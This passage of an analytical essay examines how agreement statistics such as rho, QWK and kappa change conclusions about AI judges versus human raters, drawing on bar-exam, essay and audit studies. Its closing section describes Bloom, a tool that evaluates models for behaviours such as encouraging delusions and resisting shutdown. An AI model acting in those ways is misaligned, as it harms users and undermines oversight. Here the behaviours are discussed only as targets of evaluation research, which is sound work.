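The AI passes if it beats at least half of the humans. For numerical ratings, the test can measure closeness by the distance between scores, which penalises an AI that is too lenient.

### Adding the AI to the panel

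Another fair design treats the AI as one more member of the panel and compares raters in pairs. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judge's Verdict* with 54 language models and three experts. The models and experts all scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, and the experts gave 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one.

The average Cohen's kappa between two experts was 0.801. For each model, Han and colleagues averaged its kappas with the three experts and computed

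$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{AI}} - \text{mean of the human kappas}}{\text{standard deviation of the human kappas}}$$

A model first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average. It was then called "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Of the 36 models that reached 0.80, nine failed on kappa, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

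Comparing kappas between single raters is sound, but the correlation test uses the experts' average, which is more reliable than one expert's ratings and so raises correlations. The experts' quadratic-weighted agreement was 0.79. If that approximates one expert's reliability, a fourth expert would correlate with the average of three at about 0.85. By that estimate, the threshold of 0.80 is below human level, and only 13 models reached 0.85.

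The z-score is a weaker test than it looks, because its standard deviation comes from only three kappas, and each expert contributes to two of them. The standard deviation measures how much agreement varies between pairs of experts rather than how precisely the study measured kappa, so rating more answers wouldn't make the test stricter. If one expert had rated erratically, the standard deviation would have grown and worse models would have counted as human-like.

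The published z-scores also don't fit the stated baseline. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.792, below the baseline of 0.801, but a z-score of +0.41. The z-scores appear to centre on about 0.78 instead. Only five of the 54 models reached 0.801, and the human-like group includes kappas as low as 0.753. A paired bootstrap interval for the difference between the AI's average kappa and the experts' would be easier to interpret.

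A smaller mismatch is that a model's final score could be 0.25 or 0.75, which no expert could give, because it was the average of the scores from two prompts. Unweighted kappa counts such a score as a disagreement with every expert unless the analyst rounds it first.

In the replacement test by Omar and colleagues, the AI takes one person's place in a panel of three. Only two of the three pairs then include the AI, so the panel's agreement changes by only about two thirds of the gap between AI-human and human-human agreement. A collection of photographs with known correct labels made it possible to check whether passing the test reflects accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

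### What a weak baseline permits

A comparison can meet every condition and still provide little information if the humans hardly agree. The test used by Omar and colleagues allows a three-person panel's disagreement to grow by up to 10% when the AI joins. Agreement may therefore fall by only 0.02 if it starts at 0.80, but by 0.09, nearly all of it, if it starts at 0.10. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below that, so they recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

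A low baseline can still be hard to match. On ratings of persuasiveness, human agreement was only 0.31, but adding any of the 11 AI judges reduced it to 0.18 or less, and none passed.

*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that an AI system exceeded the human baseline. The system audits "skills", reusable packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. The system and two experts each scored 75 skills from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) was 0.30 between the experts, a weak baseline, and 0.45 between the system and the experts' mean score.

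Part of that lead comes from averaging the two experts' scores. If one expert's reliability is 0.30, the mean of two has a reliability of 0.46, and another expert of the same quality would correlate with that mean at about 0.37. The system's 0.45 is still higher, but its 95% interval, 0.25 to 0.61, includes 0.37. An AI could have matched the published baseline of 0.30 even if four fifths of the variance in its scores were noise.

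Hou and colleagues also note that the system differed less from the experts' mean than the experts differed from each other. Their figures imply a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 14.9 points between the system and the experts' mean, and 18.6 between the two experts. But a third expert of the same quality would differ from the mean of the other two by only about 16.1 points, so averaging the experts' scores explains most of the gap.

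The result mostly reversed for the decision on whether to release a skill. The experts and the system sorted the skills into four categories, from "reject" to "production ready". Linear kappa was 0.27 between the experts and 0.22 between the system and the agreed category. Exact agreement was also higher between the experts, at 37% compared with 29%. The system did better only on agreement to within one category, at 83% compared with 75%. When the experts disagreed, a rule selected one of their two categories, so their errors had less chance to cancel than in the mean score.

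The baseline is also hard to interpret. "Expert 1" was two people, one of whom rated the first 45 skills and the other the remaining 30. Hou and colleagues attribute the experts' low agreement to the lack of training sessions to align their standards. The experts disagreed about the release category for all 15 academic writing skills, and the system's intraclass correlation with their mean score on these skills was −0.57. The system tended to give low scores to the writing skills that the experts rated highly, partly because it penalised long outputs and cautious scientific phrasing that the experts considered good style.

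## How the choice changes conclusions about AI and human raters

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination on a scale from 0 to 10, using the same question, model answer and grading regulation. The paper includes the individual scores, which allows a fair comparison because rho and QWK can both be computed for any pair of raters, human or AI.

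### Fifteen bar-examination answers

The 15 answers came from five candidates, who each answered three questions on partnership and company law. The examiners, called A, B and C, were trained by the Thai Bar Council and didn't compare their standards beforehand. One candidate was an AI, Claude 4.6 Opus, although the examiners didn't know this. Claude was also one of the AI judges, so it graded its own three answers.

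| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4.67 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.33 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6.30 |
| Claude | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7 | 5.93 |

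The coefficients below are new calculations from these scores, not the paper's own figures. The QWK values use the formula based on means and variances, which can handle half points.

| Pair | Rho | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| B and C | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Claude and A | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claude and B | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude and C | 0.70 | 0.69 |

On average, Claude agrees with the examiners more closely than they agree with each other, by both statistics. Its average rho with the examiners is 0.64, compared with 0.52 between examiners, and its average QWK is 0.61, compared with 0.47.

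The choice of statistic matters more if examiner A is left out. Claude's average rho with B and C is then 0.68, the same as the rho between B and C. But its average QWK with them is 0.70, while the QWK between B and C is 0.75. A researcher using rho would report a tie, while one using QWK would report that the humans were slightly ahead.

More than half of that QWK gap comes from Claude rating more harshly than B and C, by about 0.4 points on average. If Claude had the same average as each of them, its QWK with them would rise to 0.73.

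The same calculation for two other AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, shows how much the baseline depends on A:

| | Rho, all three examiners | QWK, all three examiners | Rho, B and C only | QWK, B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus and an examiner | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and an examiner | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
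| GPT-5.4 Pro and an examiner | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

All three AI judges beat the human baseline on both statistics when examiner A is included, but none clearly does on either when A is left out. The choice of human panel therefore matters more here than the choice between rho and QWK. Leaving out A is a decision made after seeing the scores, and removing the examiner who disagrees most will always raise the baseline.

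### How secure are these gaps?

With 15 answers, the small differences mean little. The 95% interval for the rho of 0.68 between B and C, calculated with Bonett and Wright's formula, is 0.19 to 0.90, so a tie at 0.68 is weak evidence that Claude and the examiners order answers equally well.

A quick way to check the QWK gap of 0.04 between the humans and Claude is to recompute it 15 times, leaving out a different answer each time. Without answer 1, Claude is ahead, at 0.754 compared with 0.749 for B and C. Without answer 9, the humans' lead grows to 0.10. The jackknife, which estimates the standard error from the spread of these 15 results, gives about 0.10 for the gap, and so a rough 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.24.

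Even Claude's larger lead over the full human baseline, 0.15 in QWK, is borderline. Its jackknife standard error is about 0.08, and the interval, from −0.02 to 0.31, just includes zero.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran their own bootstrap, resampling the 15 answers 5,000 times. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across a whole panel, instead of a pairwise statistic. Alpha was 0.36 among the three examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro (interval 0.54 to 0.91). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, computed on the same resamples, is 0.03 to 0.76, which just excludes zero. Replacing examiner A with Claude in the human panel raised alpha to 0.72 (interval for the increase 0.04 to 0.63).

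These intervals are probably too narrow, because the answers are not independent. They come from only three questions, and the examiners' alpha was 0.78 on the first, −0.34 on the second and 0.55 on the third. A different set of three questions might have included no question like the second, or two of them. Resampling individual answers doesn't capture that uncertainty, and there are too few questions to resample whole questions.

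### Three answers and two readings of the rules

Most of A's disagreement with the other examiners comes from answers 1, 2 and 3, all to the second question. In that question, a company has replaced its directors, but the change hasn't yet appeared in the official gazette. Two of the former directors buy refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The candidates had to decide whether the seller could demand payment from the company. According to the model answer, the seller could, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who act in good faith.

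In these three answers, the candidates reached the correct conclusion but, according to the study, left out that section. The grading regulation gives 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify how to score an answer with a missing section. A gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8.

A's apparent severity therefore comes mostly from the three disputed answers, which account for 16 of the 25 points by which A's total falls below B's. On the other twelve, A averages 5.50, B 6.25 and C 6.08. Adding 1.67 points to all of A's scores would equalise A's and B's averages but raise their QWK only from 0.38 to 0.49. The severity penalty in the QWK formula depends on the difference between two averages, so it can't distinguish a generally strict rater from one who applies a different rule to a few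 answers.

Claude's lead depends on the same three answers. Claude gave them 5.5, 7 and 5.5. These scores are far from A's, but slightly closer than B's and C's. Because QWK squares the distances, being slightly closer on such large disagreements makes a substantial difference. On the twelve other answers, QWK averages 0.73 between the examiners and 0.74 between Claude and an examiner, while rho averages 0.76 and 0.75 for the same pairings. Claude is slightly ahead on QWK and slightly behind on rho, but the differences are far too small to matter.

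Claude's middling scores would also look better against the examiners' average, for the reasons given in the discussion of averaging. The examiners scored answer 1 at 1, 7 and 8, an average of 5.3. Claude's score of 5.5 almost matches that average, though it is more than a point away from every examiner's score.

Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5, and three gave averages between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's reading, with an average of 2.33, though it gave one of the answers a 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that developers who choose the judge that agrees best with a human panel will tend to choose one that follows the majority and reject one that follows a legitimate minority reading. High agreement among AI judges doesn't show that they cover the range of defensible human judgments.

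This warning applies to rho as well as QWK, since both count a departure from the majority as disagreement. But the majority here is two people out of three, and the study can't show how many Thai examiners would agree with A. The AI judges didn't all adopt B and C's reading either. On answer 1, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all placed the reasoning in the "acceptable" tier, below the "good" tier that B and C chose. Counting every average of 5 or more as the majority reading overstates the agreement in the individual grades.

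### A reversal among the other AI judges

For the rest of the 26 judges, the paper gives average scores and Pearson correlations with each examiner. These figures are enough to find a case where the choice of statistic reverses the conclusion.

GPT-5.5 Pro has a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with B, the highest of any AI judge and higher than the 0.75 between B and C. But its average score is about 7.4, more than a point above B's. Its standard deviation isn't in the table, but QWK has an upper limit that doesn't depend on it. If r is the correlation, s is B's standard deviation and g is the gap between the two averages, then

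$$\text{QWK} \le \frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{s^2 + g^2}}$$

B's standard deviation is 1.40 and the gap is 1.06, so QWK between GPT-5.5 Pro and B can't exceed about 0.66. With C, the correlation is 0.69 and the upper limit on QWK is 0.55.

GPT-5.5 Pro therefore correlates with B and C about as well as they correlate with each other (0.76 on average, compared with 0.75). But its QWK with them is at least 0.14 lower than their QWK with each other, which is also 0.75. This is the same reversal as in the invented example, on a smaller scale and for the same reason. The choice of measure also changes which AI looks best. Claude's correlation with B is 0.74, lower than GPT-5.5 Pro's, but its QWK of 0.71 is higher than GPT-5.5 Pro's could be.

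Akarajaradwong and colleagues' table shows that DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale gave the twelve undisputed answers an average of 4.71 out of 10, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave them 7.41. A candidate would notice that 2.7-point difference, yet the researchers describe agreement on these answers as universal across raters.

### What rounding did to the published kappas

The study's figures for pairs of AI judges seem to show another reversal. Of the three pairs, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro have the highest rho (0.83) but the lowest QWK (0.63).

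This reversal comes from rounding. The AI judges often gave half points, and the researchers rounded all scores to whole numbers before computing QWK. On the original scores, QWK between Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro is 0.79, the highest of the three pairs. Rounding half points to the nearest even number, the default in some software, gives the published 0.63. For example, Claude gave answer 12 a 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it a 5.5. These become 4 and 6, so the one-point gap becomes two. Over all 15 answers, this rounding raises the mean squared difference from 0.83 to 1.67. Rounding half points up instead would give a QWK of 0.69.

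Only one of the human examiners' scores was a half point, so rounding hardly affected their kappas. That score explains why the paper reports 0.29 for A and C instead of 0.28. Rounding lowered the average kappa between AI judges from 0.77 to 0.71, while the average between humans stayed at 0.47. Applying the same rounding to all raters can therefore lower measured agreement in one group and not the other.

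### Essay scoring, where the gaps are larger

There is far more evidence on school and university essays, but it is hard to combine. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. It records QWK between AI and human scores for 38 of them, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, and a Pearson or Spearman correlation for 22 others, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91.

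The correlations tended to be slightly higher than the kappas, as one would expect from measures that ignore severity. But we can't tell from the synthesis how much of that difference is due to the statistic. Li and colleagues recorded a correlation only if a study didn't report QWK, so the correlations and kappas come from different studies, with different essays and models. Some papers also reported only their best result, while others reported a full range. Results could vary almost as much within a study as between studies. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and data set.

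A better test is a study that reports several statistics for the same scores. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B score 500 stories by American pupils in each of grades 6, 7 and 8, on a scale from 0 to 4. They compared three common kinds of prompt: instructions alone, instructions with scored examples, and instructions to reason step by step. They also wrote a "guided" version of each, which used a framework from educational testing to spell out what the score was meant to measure and what counted as evidence for it.

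These are the results for grade 6:

| Prompt | Exact agreement | Within one point | QWK | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.626 | 0.744 |
| With scored examples | 0.432 | 0.912 | 0.700 | 0.759 |
| Step by step | 0.376 | 0.776 | 0.500 | 0.715 |
| Guided, instructions alone | 0.492 | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.769 |
| Guided, with scored examples | 0.604 | 0.934 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
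| Guided, step by step | 0.464 | 0.856 | 0.654 | 0.761 |

The ordinary step-by-step prompt is only 0.03 worse than instructions alone when measured by rho, but 0.13 worse when measured by QWK. With the step-by-step prompt, the model gave the same score as the humans on fewer than 40% of stories and was more than one point away on more than 20%.

The main reason is probably that the model's scores were compressed. Across all three grades, the model gave 59% of stories a 2 with this prompt, while the humans gave 20% a 2. This crowding affects rho only through the ties it creates.

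Xiong and colleagues write that the correlations follow the same order as QWK across all conditions. That is true for grades 7 and 8 but not for grade 6, where the ordinary prompt with examples ranks second by QWK but fourth by both rho and exact agreement. It does well on QWK because it made fewer large errors, with 91% of its scores within one point of the human score. The guided prompt without examples matched more scores exactly but made more errors of at least two points.

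Guidance improved every kind of prompt in every grade by all four measures, so the study's main conclusion holds whichever statistic is used. But the size of the improvement varies with the statistic. For the step-by-step prompt in grade 6, guidance raised QWK by 0.15 and rho by only 0.05, which suggests that it changed how the model used the scale more than how it ordered the stories. For the prompt with examples, the gains were 0.11 in QWK and 0.07 in rho.

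Rho is higher than QWK in all 18 combinations of prompt and grade, by 0.003 to 0.215. A fixed threshold would magnify these differences. Only seven of the 18 reach the usual minimum of 0.70 for QWK, but 15 would pass if someone mistakenly applied the same minimum to rho.

None of the prompts matched the agreement between two trained human raters, who had a QWK of 0.94 to 0.96 on the full sets of stories and gave identical scores to about 91% of them. The best prompt's QWK with the final human scores was 0.81, 0.85 and 0.89 in the three grades. When human raters are this consistent, an AI can order the stories quite well and still be clearly worse than a second human rater.

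### A low coefficient with an unknown cause

The gap is even larger in university coursework. Zacharis and Papadakis (2025), in *Can AI Grade Like a Human?*, compared an AI with two human raters on 91 essays from teacher-education courses in Greece. The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1), which counts differences in severity as error and is close to QWK for this many essays, was 0.88 between the humans but only 0.41 and 0.28 between the AI and each human. The AI's scores were inflated by 2.7 to 3.3 points and bunched together.

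These coefficients are good evidence that the AI can't replace either rater without correction, but much weaker evidence about whether it can tell good essays from bad ones. Suppose the AI's scores had correlated with each human's at 0.88, the same as the humans' with each other, and had been spread as widely over the scale. A difference in averages of 1.5 standard deviations would still have reduced kappa to 0.41, and a difference of 2.1 to 0.28. If the AI had used a narrower range of scores, smaller differences in averages would have been enough to reduce kappa to those values.

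The AI may well have ordered the essays badly too, but checking that would require rho or Pearson's correlation. Either way, subtracting three points from every score wouldn't solve the problem. Zacharis and Papadakis found that the AI scored weak work too high and strong work too low, so the subtraction would further lower the strongest essays' scores, which were already too low.

The paper also reports ICC(2,k), which was 0.94 between the humans and 0.58 and 0.44 between the AI and the two humans. These figures look better because they describe the reliability of the average of two raters' scores. They would be relevant if the university planned to average the AI's mark with a person's, but not if it used the AI alone.

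### When kappa ignores the order of the categories

A paper may report rho and a kappa other than QWK. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) used an AI to summarise more than 13,000 workplace survey comments into themes. People and five AI judges then rated, from 1 to 3, how well each theme's title, description and sample quotation fitted together.

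| AI judge compared with the human ratings | Exact agreement | Kappa | Rho | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Rho is higher than kappa for all five judges and for all ten pairs of AI judges. Most of this gap probably arises because the kappa in this study is unweighted, so it ignores the order of the categories and gives no credit for a near miss. Ordinal alpha, in the last column, penalises differences in severity, yet it is within 0.03 of rho for every judge. This suggests that the gap is not mainly due to judges being too strict or too lenient.

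The best judge also depends on the statistic. Sonnet 3.5 comes first by kappa and Llama 3.3 by rho, while Llama and Claude 2.1 tie on exact agreement. These differences are too small to support a choice among these three judges. The 70 summaries had three themes each, which gives about 210 ratings. Even if all the ratings were independent, the 95% interval for Llama's rho would run from 0.53 to 0.71, a range that includes the rho of every judge except Titan Express.

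Bedemariam and colleagues conclude that AI judges are comparable to human raters, but their table treats the people as a single rater, so it contains no human-human figure to compare with. Rho can't determine whether enough data had been rated, although they explain it as a way to do so. A rho of 0.63 can come from ten ratings or ten thousand, and only the confidence interval around it would differ.

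### Scores with a cut-off

Severity matters most when a score triggers a decision. In a University of Cambridge report on AI marking, AI systems and human markers chose the same degree band for only 35% to 65% of the work. The gap was largest for the best and the poorest submissions. According to the university's news article on the report, an essay marked 75 by a person got several points less from every AI system on average, while one marked 50 got several points more. Some of that is ordinary measurement error, but a student loses the better degree whatever the cause, and a correlation between the marks wouldn't show how often this happens.

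The same problem arises in tests of AI safety. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has released Bloom, a tool that tests language models for unwanted behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them on the model and has an AI judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

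To validate the judge in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Anthropic's announcement of the tool also gives the lower correlations, including 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1, calculated with Bonett and Wright's formula, is 0.72 to 0.93.

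This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 orders transcripts much as the researchers do. But it may overstate how well the judge would do in ordinary use, because Gupta and colleagues chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise rho, and had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The published comparison also has only one set of human labels, so it doesn't show whether a second person would have reached 0.86.

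A high rho doesn't show that the elicitation rate is right, because that rate depends on how many scores reach 7. Suppose human raters give one model a 6 on eight of ten transcripts and an 8 on the other two, and give a second model a 3 on six transcripts and an 8 on four. The elicitation rates are 20% and 40%, so the second model looks worse. A judge that scores everything one point higher has a rho of 1 with the human scores, but it turns the first model's 6s into 7s and raises its rate to 100%, while the second model's rate stays at 40%. Using the same judge for every model doesn't prevent this, because a constant upward shift raises the rate more for models with more transcripts just below the cut-off.

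Gupta and colleagues recognised that rho wasn't enough, so they also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, they found no systematic error. This makes it unlikely that the judge often mistakes harmless behaviour for a severe case. It is less reassuring about transcripts near the cut-off, where a human score of 6 and an AI score of 7 count as different outcomes. To see whether such cases distort the elicitation rate, researchers would need to count how many transcripts the judge moves across the cut-off in each direction.
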